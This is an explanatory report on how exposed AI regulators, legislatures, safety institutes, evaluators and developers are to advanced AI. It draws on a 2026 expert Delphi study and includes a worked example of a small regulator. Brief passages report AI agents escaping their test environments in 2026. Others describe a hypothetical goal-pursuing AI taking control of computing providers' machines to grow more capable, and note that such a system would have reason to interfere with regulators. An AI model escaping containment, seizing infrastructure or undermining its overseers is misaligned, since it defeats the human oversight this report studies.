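# How vulnerable the people and bodies that govern AI are to advanced AI, and why

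## Who governs AI, and what would it mean for them to be vulnerable?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, tests and company policies through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Many bodies share this work. Parliaments pass laws, agencies enforce them, committees of engineers spell out what compliance means in practice, testers examine models, and judges settle disputes. These bodies are also workplaces, with inboxes, software suppliers, budgets and tired staff, so advanced AI can hurt them as it can hurt a bank or a hospital, though most writing on the subject is about how well they protect everyone else. Advanced AI can also make them ineffective while leaving them intact. How vulnerable they are depends a good deal on which of these two kinds of harm is meant.

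### The bodies that make and apply the rules

Legislatures write the law. In July 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover only developers training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one clause would bar states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though in November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their leaders have not yet decided whether AI should have its own committee.

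Regulators enforce the law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In early November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, about AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools) that had got out of their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies do report incidents but that the Commission has no overall picture and had learnt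 of some cases from the press (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and South Korea each run one, and experts from both institutes took part in the large survey in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Standards bodies turn a general legal duty into technical steps. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* notes that three European organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, have this task for the AI Act.

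Outside evaluators test and audit AI systems built by others. IAPP's *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem* (2025) puts commercial evaluators among the "assurance and tool vendors", which conduct external audits, test systems and review code and data. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the EU's AI Act requires makers of very capable models to bring in external experts for testing, and that the Commission had asked the biggest companies how they were doing so.

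Courts get involved after rules are made. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Individuals can complain to an authority or enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). American judges may have to decide whether some state AI laws stand, because an executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them.

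These bodies do different jobs, and a single label hides some of the differences. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, an automated classification of about 1,000 governance documents, distinguishes proposers who draft the rules, enforcers who oversee compliance, monitors who track whether the rules work, and targets who must comply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses one broader category, governance actors, for any entity that creates or enforces "laws, regulations, standards or guidelines" for AI. Parliaments, agencies and standards committees fit this definition easily, and courts fit as enforcers. Evaluators and some safety institutes fit less well because they measure but leave the decisions to others. An expert's rating of governance actors as a group is therefore decent evidence about a ministry but weaker evidence about a small testing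 firm.

### Why AI developers belong in the account

A general-purpose AI developer creates foundation models, which other people can use for many different tasks. Surveys list these companies separately from governance actors, reasonably, because they sell the product, can rewrite their own rules, and are unelected. But they also govern AI, and *Advanced AI Governance* lists several governance tools that only a developer can use. One is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a company's written commitments about the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable. Others are internal audit teams and a board's authority to pause research.

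The same review separates actors whose decisions directly shape the outcome from actors who act by changing someone else's decision. A company's own staff can hold back a model themselves, while a regulator usually has to get the company to do it.

Lawmakers increasingly build on developers' self-governance. Members of both US parties support bills that would require developers of the most advanced models to set up a risk-based framework for their own development and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under both designs, the company writes the rules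 first and the state checks them afterwards. If something damages the company's judgement or systems while it writes and applies those rules, the state ends up relying on flawed rules or flawed compliance. An account of who governs AI should include the companies because, as Saeri and colleagues observe, efforts to manage many AI risks have so far come mainly from frontier developers' voluntary self-governance and from regulation aimed at those developers.

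### Vulnerability and responsibility

The definitions of vulnerability and responsibility used here come from the same research team, at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which needed them for a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. The team defined vulnerability as an actor's exposure and sensitivity to a particular risk. Exposure is how far the actor's "people, operations, and assets interact with or are dependent on AI systems". Sensitivity is "the extent to which an actor would be harmed if the hazard materialized", whether directly or indirectly.

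Each expert gave a single vulnerability rating per actor and risk, from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). A single rating is simple, but it doesn't show why an actor is vulnerable. A 4 could describe an agency that uses AI everywhere and would suffer moderately if the AI failed, or one that barely uses AI but would never recover from one bad incident.

Responsibility is a different quantity, and the experts rated it separately. It has three components:

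- obligation, or how far the actor "should proactively lead or initiate efforts to address the risk"
- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, or how far it "causes or contributes to the harms"

How much causal influence a regulator has depends on which of Saeri and colleagues' wordings is used. Under the first, an agency that has never trained a model contributes little to the harm. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe causal influence as belonging to whoever allows the harm to happen by failing to act, and under that wording the agency may have a great deal of it.

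An actor can be highly vulnerable but have little responsibility, or the reverse. The experts' ratings often show this, with the public the most vulnerable and developers and governance actors the most responsible. People tend to confuse the two when skill is involved, as when they call a regulator with no engineers vulnerable. Under these definitions, the lack of engineers counts first against the regulator's capability, which is part of responsibility. It affects vulnerability only through sensitivity, because a body suffers more from a wrong answer when nobody there can spot it.

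### Two senses of harm

Sensitivity is about harm, which can mean two things for a public body. AI can harm the body and its staff through stolen files, lost money, lawsuits or ruined careers. The body can also lose its ability to do its job even if its people and property are unharmed. The phrase "direct or indirect" is broad enough to cover both, but experts disagree about whether a body that fails at its job is itself harmed.

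Virkkunen's complaint is about vulnerability in the second sense. If the AI Office learns about incidents from the newspapers and has to ask how many took place in Europe, it is in a poor position to supervise the companies behind them, even though it loses no money and none of its staff are injured.

The same problem arises in the Delphi study, where one of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning rules and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. For a regulator, that risk is nearly the same as the second sense of harm. Asking how vulnerable regulators are to governance failure comes close to asking how badly they suffer from their own failure, so two sensible experts could agree on all the facts and still give very different numbers.

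### An imagined regulator of 80 people

A hypothetical national AI regulator has a staff of 80, including twelve case officers. Companies send it 1,200 filings a year, mostly safety plans and incident reports, which average 200 pages each and total 240,000 pages. At 30 pages an hour, reading them would take 8,000 hours, the full working year of five officers. So the agency buys an AI tool that summarizes each filing in four pages. Reading the summaries takes 160 hours, and the officers use the time they save for inspections.

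The agency is exposed to AI through the tool its case officers work with every day. They use the tool's summaries to decide which filings deserve a closer look. Confidential documents pass through the supplier's cloud, and the supplier may well have built the tool on a model from one of the companies the agency supervises. The agency also has exposure it never chose, because anyone can send its staff an AI-generated email or voice message.

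Its sensitivity depends on how long the tool fails. The officers can do the reading themselves for a day with some annoyance, but if the tool fails for a year, five of the twelve have to go back to reading full time and inspections suffer.

An error that is hard to notice is worse. Suppose the tool leaves a serious disclosure out of one summary in a hundred, and so misses twelve a year. If the officers compare a random one in twenty summaries with the originals, they will catch an average of 0.6 missing disclosures a year, or about one every twenty months. Checking every second summary would catch six a year, but it would take 4,000 hours, the time of two and a half officers. An agency ten times the size, with the same tool and the same number of filings, could easily spare them, but they are a fifth of this agency's case officers. The two agencies rely on the tool equally, but its mistakes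 harm the smaller one more.

Harm has two senses here. In the first, everyone notices the harm. For example, thieves break into the supplier's cloud and publish the filings, companies sue over their trade secrets, strangers get the staff's home addresses, and the director resigns.

In the second case, eleven or twelve serious disclosures have gone unread, including one about a model that is still on sale. The year still looks good to staff, because nothing leaks, salaries arrive on time, and the annual report shows more inspections than ever.

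One kind of harm can lead to the other. After a leak, companies may give the agency only what the law requires, so it sees less. Fixing one harm can also worsen the other. If the director bans the tool, the agency's exposure falls and thieves can no longer reach the filings through the supplier, but five officers have to go back to reading filings and the inspections stop. Reducing a regulator's exposure therefore does not always make it better able to regulate, and its legal obligation stays the same.

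### Five routes of harm

Harm of either kind can reach a governing body in at least five ways.

- Its staff may have too little knowledge and time to judge a system that the developer understands far better and can change within months.
- Companies, foreign governments or its own political masters may press it to soften its rules or to stop enforcing them.
- Someone may use AI to persuade, impersonate or mislead the officials who take the decisions, or an AI tool may mislead them without anyone intending it.
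- Attackers may use AI to break into its computer systems, or may turn its own AI tools against it.
- If AI replaces much of human work, a government may lose the tax income and the dependence on its citizens that give it both the means and the reason to govern on their behalf.

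## Which actors do experts rate as most exposed?

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each of 24 AI risks. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data as the least. Governance actors are somewhere in between. They are hard to place more exactly because the paper's text includes vulnerability figures only for the public, users, developers and suppliers. The ratings for governance actors appear only in the charts, one risk at a time.

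### How the experts gave their ratings

The research team recruited 272 people from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed either at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk, or at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank. All but three had the job experience, and 228 met both criteria. They came through personal invitations, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public form where people could put themselves forward.

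The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include familiar problems such as fraud and loss of privacy, and more speculative ones such as AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varies. Lack of transparency had 163 raters, governance failure 155, cyberattacks and weapons 84, and environmental harm 34.

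The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 fields of risk. For each field, experts were asked to rate how vulnerable seven actors and 14 economic sectors were, and how responsible the seven actors were. That makes 28 ratings per field, or 224 for someone with eight fields, not counting any questions about severity. Experts could also answer "don't know".

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and again in November, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. The comments came with summaries. The paper reproduces one example of a severity question, in which an AI system wrote the summary. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

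This method lets experts correct misunderstandings and learn from those who know a field better, and anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group. But the later rounds started with each expert's earlier answers already filled in to save work. Anyone short of time could leave a couple of hundred ratings unchanged, so a rating that stayed the same doesn't necessarily reflect a firm view.

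### The actor ratings

Each result is a median, the middle rating when all the ratings are lined up from lowest to highest. The table gives the typical range of medians across the risks where the paper's text states one.

| Actor | Who belongs to it | Vulnerability (1–5) | Responsibility (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected stakeholders | People and bodies that AI decisions affect indirectly | 4–5 | 2–3 |
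| AI users | Those who use or rely on AI without modifying it much | 4–5 | At most moderate |
| General-purpose AI developers | Makers of foundation models | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Specialized AI developers | Makers of AI for one application or industry | 3–4 | No figure in the text |
| AI deployers | Those who put AI into products, services or their own operations | No figure in the text | Moderate to high on many risks |
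| Governance actors | Those who create or enforce rules for AI | No figure in the text | 4–5 |
| Infrastructure providers | Suppliers of computing power, cloud services or data | Mostly 2 | Comparatively low |

The ratings for users and affected stakeholders hold across nearly all the risks. Infrastructure providers score low except on four risks: environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, security holes in AI systems, and dangerous capabilities. Two of these involve attacks on computers, a reasonable concern for data centre owners.

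Saeri and colleagues name users and affected stakeholders as the most vulnerable and infrastructure providers as the least, so governance actors must fall between about 2 and somewhere under 5 overall, anywhere from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable. Experts therefore see regulators as neither the most vulnerable nor the least vulnerable group, but the text doesn't show whether they rate regulators above or below the developers that regulators supervise.

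The low end of that range probably understates how vulnerable many governing bodies are, because the seven categories describe roles, and one organization can have several of them. The imagined regulator of 80 people is a governance actor because it makes and enforces rules. It is also an AI user because it relies every day on an AI tool it did not build, and experts gave users a 4 or 5 on almost every risk. If it offers the public a chatbot, it is a deployer too. Similarly, a developer is also a user if its engineers write code with its model. An assessment of a particular agency should therefore include the users' ratings, at least for risks that arise from using AI, such as overreliance (trusting an AI system's output more than its accuracy warrants).

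The ratings for "AI users" may overstate how exposed a ministry is. Many experts may have pictured a teenager with a chatbot, who lacks the protection a ministry gets from its lawyers and procurement office.

The experts did not always read the categories as the team intended. One wrote that the survey needed another type of actor for people affected by AI, such as someone refused a loan because of a biased system. The survey already had that category, called "affected stakeholder". The definitions appeared in tooltips, which open when the cursor rests on a word, and would be easy to miss while filling in 224 ratings.

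### The sector ratings

The sector ratings also include these bodies. Saeri and colleagues adapted 14 sectors from the standard North American industry classification, two of which cover government.

*National security* means the armed forces: army, navy, air force, marines, military police and national guard. It is among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and finance. Experts agreed that it is very vulnerable to dangerous AI capabilities and to weapons and cyberattacks, with median ratings of 4 to 5.

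*Public administration* covers the rest of government, including courts, police, legislatures, mayors' offices and the agencies that run public services or oversee matters such as air quality. Most of the bodies that govern AI belong here, but the text gives no rating for this sector either. Like governance actors, it seems to be in the middle, since it is neither among the three most vulnerable sectors nor among those the paper singles out for low median ratings of 2 to 3 (accommodation and food, agriculture and manufacturing, and arts and entertainment).

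The high national security rating does not apply to AI regulators, which usually have no weapons systems and have fewer foreign enemies and secret networks than an army does. A safety institute inside a civilian ministry counts as public administration, even if its name includes the word "security".

Other governing bodies fall into several different sectors. An evaluator that tests models for a fee would probably count as professional and technical services, which includes IT consultants. A large AI developer could fall under information, which includes data processing, or under scientific research, which includes technology laboratories. Such a company gets a 3 or 4 when classified as a developer, but the information sector is one of the most vulnerable groups in the economy.

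A sector's rating reflects the particular harms that its work attracts. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told MIT Sloan that the top three sectors are each vulnerable in different ways because of their specific characteristics. The information sector's worst ratings are for disinformation and loss of privacy, while finance's are for fraud, security holes in AI systems and failures of those systems. Health care, just outside the top three, has median ratings of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. An AI regulator shares some of the vulnerabilities of several sectors. It holds confidential files, as a hospital does, and its statements can move share prices, which makes it worth impersonating.

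### What counts as consensus

Saeri and colleagues describe expert consensus in three different ways. This matters because readers might reasonably give more weight to the ratings that the study's charts mark as consensus.

All three versions require at least 90% of the ratings to be within one point of the median. The captions of the charts stop there. The paper's methods section adds that more than 60% of ratings must be exactly on the median, and the supplement sets this second bar at more than 50%. The difference sounds minor, but it changes which ratings pass. Suppose 20 experts rate how vulnerable governance actors are to fraud:

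| How the 20 experts answer | Median | Within one point | On the median | Charts' rule | Supplement's rule | Methods section's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 2, three 3s, thirteen 4s, three 5s | 4 | 95% | 65% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One 2, four 3s, eleven 4s, four 5s | 4 | 95% | 55% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ten 2s, ten 4s | 3 | 100% | 0% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The first two rows are nearly the same, and both average 3.9. Under the strictest rule, two experts changing their minds would be enough to remove the "consensus" label.

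The last row is more worrying. Half the experts rate governance actors as minimally vulnerable, half rate them as highly vulnerable, and none rate them as moderately vulnerable. Under the charts' rule, this counts as perfect agreement on "moderately vulnerable". Such a split could easily happen with a category this broad, if half the panel pictures a large ministry and the other half a small standards committee. The supplement describes a spread over three points of the scale as too relaxed a standard, and its second condition deals with the problem, but the charts' captions leave that condition out.

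The *AI Priority Risk View* on MIT's website plots each actor's vulnerability next to its responsibility. According to its explanatory text, longer bars mean stronger agreement among the experts. In the paper's version of the chart, a longer bar means a higher median, and bold numbers mark consensus. Readers could therefore take a long bar for governance actors to mean either that experts agree or that these actors are highly vulnerable.

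Experts reached consensus on 81% of the actor and risk pairs with a median rating of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The rules for consensus could explain part of this gap. If the median of 20 ratings is 5, at least 11 of them must be 5s, which automatically meets the supplement's 50% condition. Ratings with a median of 3 may not meet it.

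The 90% condition has the opposite effect, because it is easier to meet in the middle of the scale. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count as close to a median of 3, while only 4 and 5 count as close to a median of 5. The paper doesn't specify which rule lies behind the two percentages. If it was the charts' rule, as the surrounding text suggests, the difference in agreement is larger than it looks, because most middling pairs failed to reach consensus even with the easier test. It would also mean that in the 86% of middling pairs without consensus, more than one expert in ten answered either "not at all" or "extremely" vulnerable.

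This matters for governance actors and developers because they are the most likely to have mid-range ratings. The study's strongest finding is that the public is vulnerable, which few people doubted, while its findings about the bodies that are supposed to protect the public are much less certain.

Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, unlike disagreement about responsibility, which they see as largely about values. Better evidence could therefore in principle settle disagreement about vulnerability. This seems right for fraud or cyberattacks, where someone could count the losses. It's less convincing for governance failure, where experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a failing regulator has itself been harmed.

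### A vulnerability rating is not a forecast

The study's definition of vulnerability leaves out how likely a risk is, so an actor can be extremely vulnerable to something that never happens. MIT's *Vulnerability* page presents the same ratings but obscures this point by describing them as showing who is likely to be affected.

Likelihood came in under a separate set of questions, in which experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity for the years 2025 to 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm of another kind. If companies and governments carry on as before, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The averages for some of the risks that bear most on governing bodies were:

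- 21.5% for dangerous capabilities
- 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks
- 18.0% for the concentration of power
- 16.6% for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems

Governance failure was in the same region, at roughly 14% or a little more.

The study's severity scale includes damage to governments. One of its ten kinds of harm is harm to democratic norms, where level 4 includes the breakdown of democratic institutions and level 5 includes their collapse worldwide. An expert who gave power concentration a high chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of parliaments that had lost their power, an extreme form of vulnerability for a governance actor. The published averages don't distinguish this kind of harm from deaths or financial losses.

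Experts also answered the severity questions for a second scenario, in which companies and governments take pragmatic and cost-effective steps. Their estimated chance of catastrophe falls by about ten points, to 7%, for competitive dynamics, and to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. This scenario assumes that governments can take those steps, so the lower figures are too optimistic if AI has already weakened governments through any of the routes described earlier.

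These percentages are probably too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, and earlier research on long-range forecasts found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a record of accurate prediction do. Saeri and colleagues compared their severity results with forecasting platforms and found the two broadly consistent, but only within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 20% would count as consistent with one of 2%.

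The paper has no such check for the actor ratings. The earlier surveys it cites mostly treated the danger from AI as a single risk, and few compared different risks, let alone different potential victims.

### The people most at risk are not the ones in charge

Experts rated affected stakeholders as the most vulnerable, but gave them only 2 to 3 for responsibility. They gave their highest responsibility ratings, medians of 4 to 5, to general-purpose developers and governance actors. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panel member and co-founder of the AI governance company Trustible, called this imbalance one of the study's most striking conclusions, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*.

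The paper is less consistent about the other actors. It first describes infrastructure providers as having comparatively low responsibility and users as having moderate responsibility at most, but later lists both among the actors with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. These inconsistencies don't affect the contrast between the two ends of the scale.

Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard here, meaning that someone takes too much risk because others would bear the harm. A developer that releases an unsafe model gains customers, while most of the harm falls on strangers. They point out that other industries have the same split. In aviation, for example, passengers die in crashes that engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing. Aviation deals with this through compulsory standards, enforcement, legal liability and a public that tolerates very little risk. Saeri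 and colleagues think AI has few equivalents so far.

The argument is sound within its limits, but the ratings support it less strongly than the headline suggests. Developers are rated 3 to 4 for vulnerability and the public 4 to 5, so the difference is typically about one point on a five-point scale. Experts evidently think developers have a lot to lose too. That loss may not make developers careful if it comes years later or falls on a company that expects to be first, but the study did not cover this.

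For governance actors, the moral hazard argument depends on how experts rate their vulnerability, a figure the text leaves out. If experts think a regulator would be barely affected when AI goes wrong, it has little reason of its own to act and needs more outside pressure, for example from elections or parliamentary oversight. If they think it would suffer badly, it has plenty of reason to act but may be unable to, so it needs more protection. The finding that governance actors are not the *most* vulnerable is compatible with both cases.

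An AI regulator may use the same models it supervises, so a fault in one of them could affect both the product and the inspection. This is another difference from aviation, where a plane crash doesn't stop the authority from inspecting other planes. The usual remedies the authors list, standards and enforcement, only work if the body in charge of them is working. A governance actor's vulnerability therefore matters more to everyone else when the actor has high responsibility, even if its own vulnerability rating is modest.

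### How far to trust the ratings

Few of the raters worked in the bodies this question is about. Of the 227 experts whose type of employer the paper records, 12 worked in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. Nearly 70% worked at universities or other research organizations.

Even fewer government employees rated each single risk, because experts rated only their own fields. If government employees chose fields as everyone else did, about four of them rated cyberattacks and weapons and about seven rated governance failure. Four people out of 84 can hardly move a median. The ratings of governance actors are therefore mostly outsiders' opinions about what would happen inside a ministry if something went wrong. Outsiders can be good judges of this, and some of these academics have surely advised or worked for governments. Officials might also play down the weaknesses of their own offices.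 But exposure depends on details that an outsider is unlikely to know, such as how many staff at an agency paste confidential documents into a chatbot.

The panel was also mostly Western. About 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Seventeen were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. A regulator in a small country with no AI industry has to supervise foreign companies from a distance, and could be vulnerable in ways that few of these experts have seen.

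Of the 826 people whom the team or their colleagues invited to take the survey, 163 (20%) completed it. The team could not track response rates for the public form and the professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts. This would raise the ratings in general but should affect the order of the actors less, since a worried expert would presumably worry about all of them. The ranking, with the public at the top and infrastructure providers at the bottom, is therefore more reliable than any particular rating. But it is not much use for a group known only to fall somewhere in the middle.

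The most serious problem for this question is the single category for governance actors. Saeri and colleagues admit that "infrastructure provider" combines sellers of data with sellers of computing power, which differ in both vulnerability and responsibility, and that their experts noticed this. They don't make the same admission about governance actors, though a national parliament and a volunteer standards committee surely differ more than two kinds of supplier do. A parliament can vote itself more money, while a standards committee can hardly replace members whose employers call them back. Outside evaluators have no category of their own. The median rating for governance actors on a given risk may therefore not describe any actual body.

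The paper appeared in June 2026, but the experts gave their ratings in the autumn of 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments. Knowing about these incidents could have led the experts to give higher ratings to developers, whose systems were involved, and perhaps to regulators. It could also have made very little difference if the experts already had such events in mind.

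## What reasons do experts give for their ratings?

Experts in the Delphi study could add written comments to their ratings, and Saeri and colleagues published a selection in a supplement. Experts who see governing bodies and developers as more vulnerable mostly argue that AI can distort these groups' decisions, through political pressure or deception. Those who see them as less vulnerable argue that other people suffer the damage. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what "harm" and "exposure" mean.

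### Where the comments come from

The supplement contains about 120 excerpts, at most five for each risk. Saeri and colleagues looked for clear comments that reflected a pattern across several experts, added a new argument and named something concrete. About 30 of the excerpts explain vulnerability ratings, and the rest are about severity, responsibility or the expert's top concerns. Only one of the 30 is labelled "AI Governance Actor", though several others mention ministers, regulators or governments.

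The excerpts show which arguments experts made, but not how many experts made them. The supplement has no counts or names, and a few experts could account for a large share of it. Four comments appear word for word under two or three different risks.

Commenting was optional, and people who agreed with the majority had little reason to comment. Several excerpts openly reject the majority view, including one whose author admits that it "may not be consensus". The excerpts therefore probably overrepresent dissent on the panel.

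### Competition and lobbying

In the only comment labelled as about governance actors, the expert rates them "highly vulnerable" to competitive dynamics, or the AI race. The expert's first reason is that a change in the political climate can shift what a governing body works on, as with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI safety institute. The second is that the race leads the largest developers to lobby harder for deregulation, or to set de facto standards before anyone has agreed on them.

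The institute's case shows that such a body is easy to redirect, but not that competition redirected it, because a newly elected government can change an agency's priorities without an AI race. Lobbying is more closely linked to the race, since a company that fears falling behind has more to gain from removing a rule that slows it down. But a rule that slows all domestic companies equally doesn't change which of them is ahead. The argument is strongest when the rule doesn't apply to foreign competitors, because companies can then tell a minister that the whole country will lose.

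Saeri and colleagues also argue that competition punishes a cautious developer, giving it a reason to press for weaker regulation or to offer self-regulation instead. They warn that developers and governance actors could therefore weaken together, when each should make up for the other's failings. This is their own inference, which the ratings don't test.

Another expert is more hopeful and thinks developers could reduce the pressure to race with only a little coordination. For example, they could jointly own an insurance company that sets minimum safety standards for its members. Governments could help by getting competitors and insurers to share information about incidents. If this is right, a governing body can reduce its vulnerability to domestic competition. The expert is less sure about competition between countries, where no single government can arrange such a scheme.

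### Manipulation and false information

In several comments, experts say that important people are no harder to fool than anyone else. One expert sees no basic difference between programmers, chief executives, ministers and ordinary users, because AI-driven manipulation works on biases and fears that all humans have. In a similar comment about fraud, an expert predicts that chief executives and ministers will "regularly fall for scams and manipulations".

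Even if ministers are as gullible as everyone else, ministries can be less vulnerable, because an organization can arrange its work so that one person's mistake does little damage. Suppose each of the 80 employees at the imagined regulator has a 2% chance of falling for a convincing fake in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. If any employee can release confidential files, the agency will probably have a leak most years. If two particular officers must both approve a release, and the fakes fool them independently, the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500.

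Real officers are rarely so independent. The same fake could fool both of them, and if the second approves whatever the first has signed, the chance rises back towards 2%. Officials are also more attractive targets than most people, because a forged instruction from a minister can achieve more than one from a stranger. The comments are persuasive about individuals but barely cover the procedures that protect an office.

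One expert rated public administration as extremely vulnerable to disinformation and surveillance. The expert agreed with a summary of earlier comments, which included the point that AI could help foreigners get around the rule that staff must disclose foreign contacts, but was also worried about harm from the officials' own employer. The expert added that career officials in the United States were becoming more politicized and that the current administration was monitoring them. The expert had seen evidence of the political pressure, but cited only news stories and "(plausible) speculations" for the use of AI in monitoring staff.

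Two further comments argue that no actor is safe from false information, because none has a "universal verifier", a dependable way to check what is true. According to one, companies already struggle to verify their employees, and governments struggle to verify their citizens. AI agents can act in a user's name on most websites, including government ones, and someone with many agents could submit their own view thousands of times to a public consultation.

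However, if nobody has a universal verifier, its absence cannot explain why one actor should get a higher rating than another. A regulator also doesn't need to check everything, only who sent a filing and whether its contents are true. Unlike a member of the public, it can demand documents and punish lies. These powers help most when there is an independent record to compare with the filing, and much less when the only evidence about a model's behaviour is the developer's own tests.

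A more sceptical expert doubted that the public was extremely vulnerable to false information, arguing that AI can't make things much worse because many people already know little and get misleading news from television. The same argument suggests that regulators are more vulnerable, because an agency that starts with fairly good information has more to lose.

One expert could have written most of the comments in this group. The phrase "universal verifier" appears in the comments on both false information and the loss of a shared reality. The person who expects ministers to fall for scams also mentions giving a similar rating for misinformation and surveillance.

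### Systems that are hard to check

Some experts worry that nobody can tell what an AI system is doing. One imagines 100 or 200 linked agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia, and asks who could audit them. Another points out that more and more regulations require companies to explain how their systems reach decisions, which is very hard when the systems are this opaque. A third, writing about health care, argues that doctors can't validate or challenge a recommendation they don't understand.

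An inspector has the same difficulty as the doctor, but can partly overcome it by testing. A car inspector can measure how quickly a car stops without knowing how its brakes are designed. But a test only covers the conditions the inspector thought to try, and 200 interacting agents can get into far more situations than a car can.

Two comments play the problem down. One expert gives opacity a low chance of causing harm because any damage comes through other risks on the list, such as discrimination or misaligned AI. This is reasonable when estimating severity, since it avoids counting the same deaths twice, but it's less convincing for regulators, whose work suffers as soon as they can't establish what a system did. The other expert thinks proper transparency and controls could contain the risks from interacting agents, which assumes the problem the first group describes is already solved.

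A different risk with systems that people can check is that they stop checking. One expert raised several vulnerability ratings for overreliance after noticing that generative AI is nearly accurate, so its users gradually become less suspicious and miss its big mistakes. The comment doesn't mention regulators, but it fits the imagined agency well, since few case officers would check the hundredth summary against the original after 99 good ones.

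### Threats to developers and computing providers

One expert, commenting on governance failure, argues that weak rules endanger AI developers themselves. A company could earn trillions from AI that automates the whole economy, but if it loses control of that AI, other people bear most of the harm. This gives every developer an incentive to hurry, so each one's employees are in danger from the other developers.

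A simple calculation shows why caution by one company doesn't solve this. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone:

| What the developers do | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 9.6% |
| One developer halves its own risk | 8.7% |
| All five halve their risk | 4.9% |

Acting alone, the careful developer pays the full cost of its safety work but lowers its own danger by less than one percentage point. If a rule binds all five developers, its danger falls by almost half for the same cost. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to want an effective regulator, provided they believe the disaster is possible and expect competitors to obey.

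One expert raised the developers' rating for false information because of lawsuits, and added that the EU might ban products, demand changes or impose large fines. These would hurt a company without ruining it. Saeri and colleagues similarly attribute developers' middling ratings to liability, damage to their reputation and action by regulators. This makes the effect of a failing regulator on developers hard to score. They would be safer from fines, which matter to a company that thinks mainly about the next few years, but in more danger from their competitors.

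Theft is another reason to rate developers as more vulnerable. One expert writes that if training a model costs a trillion dollars, hacking the company and stealing the model costs far less. The same expert argues that every type of actor must be vulnerable, since attackers using AI have already hit all of them. Those attacks show that attackers can get in, but not how much harm they do to the victim.

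Computing providers have low ratings on most risks, but one expert considers them "extremely vulnerable" to AI that pursues goals of its own. The expert reasons that the most advanced models will run on and interact with their machines, and that a system that gained control of the machines could use them to become more capable. The first reason concerns exposure, which fits the study's definition of vulnerability, but the second explains why an attack might happen, which affects likelihood instead. No published comment applies this idea to regulators, though a system that wanted to avoid restrictions would have a reason to interfere with them too.

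In a separate comment, an expert rates these providers highly vulnerable to governance failure because many AI services depend on a few large cloud companies, and one breakdown could spread to all of them. But this mostly describes the vulnerability of the providers' customers, including any regulator whose AI tool runs on one of those clouds. The comment therefore gives an agency more reason to worry about its own dependence on these suppliers than about the risk to the suppliers themselves.

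### Who profits and who pays

In a comment on inequality and unemployment, one expert makes the fullest case for low ratings, going through the economy group by group. The expert rates the vulnerability of workers in routine office jobs as "very high" and that of frontier developers and cloud companies as "low", because developers collect the profits and attract the talent, and cloud companies sell more computing power. The expert adds that developers still face some risk from regulators and bad publicity.

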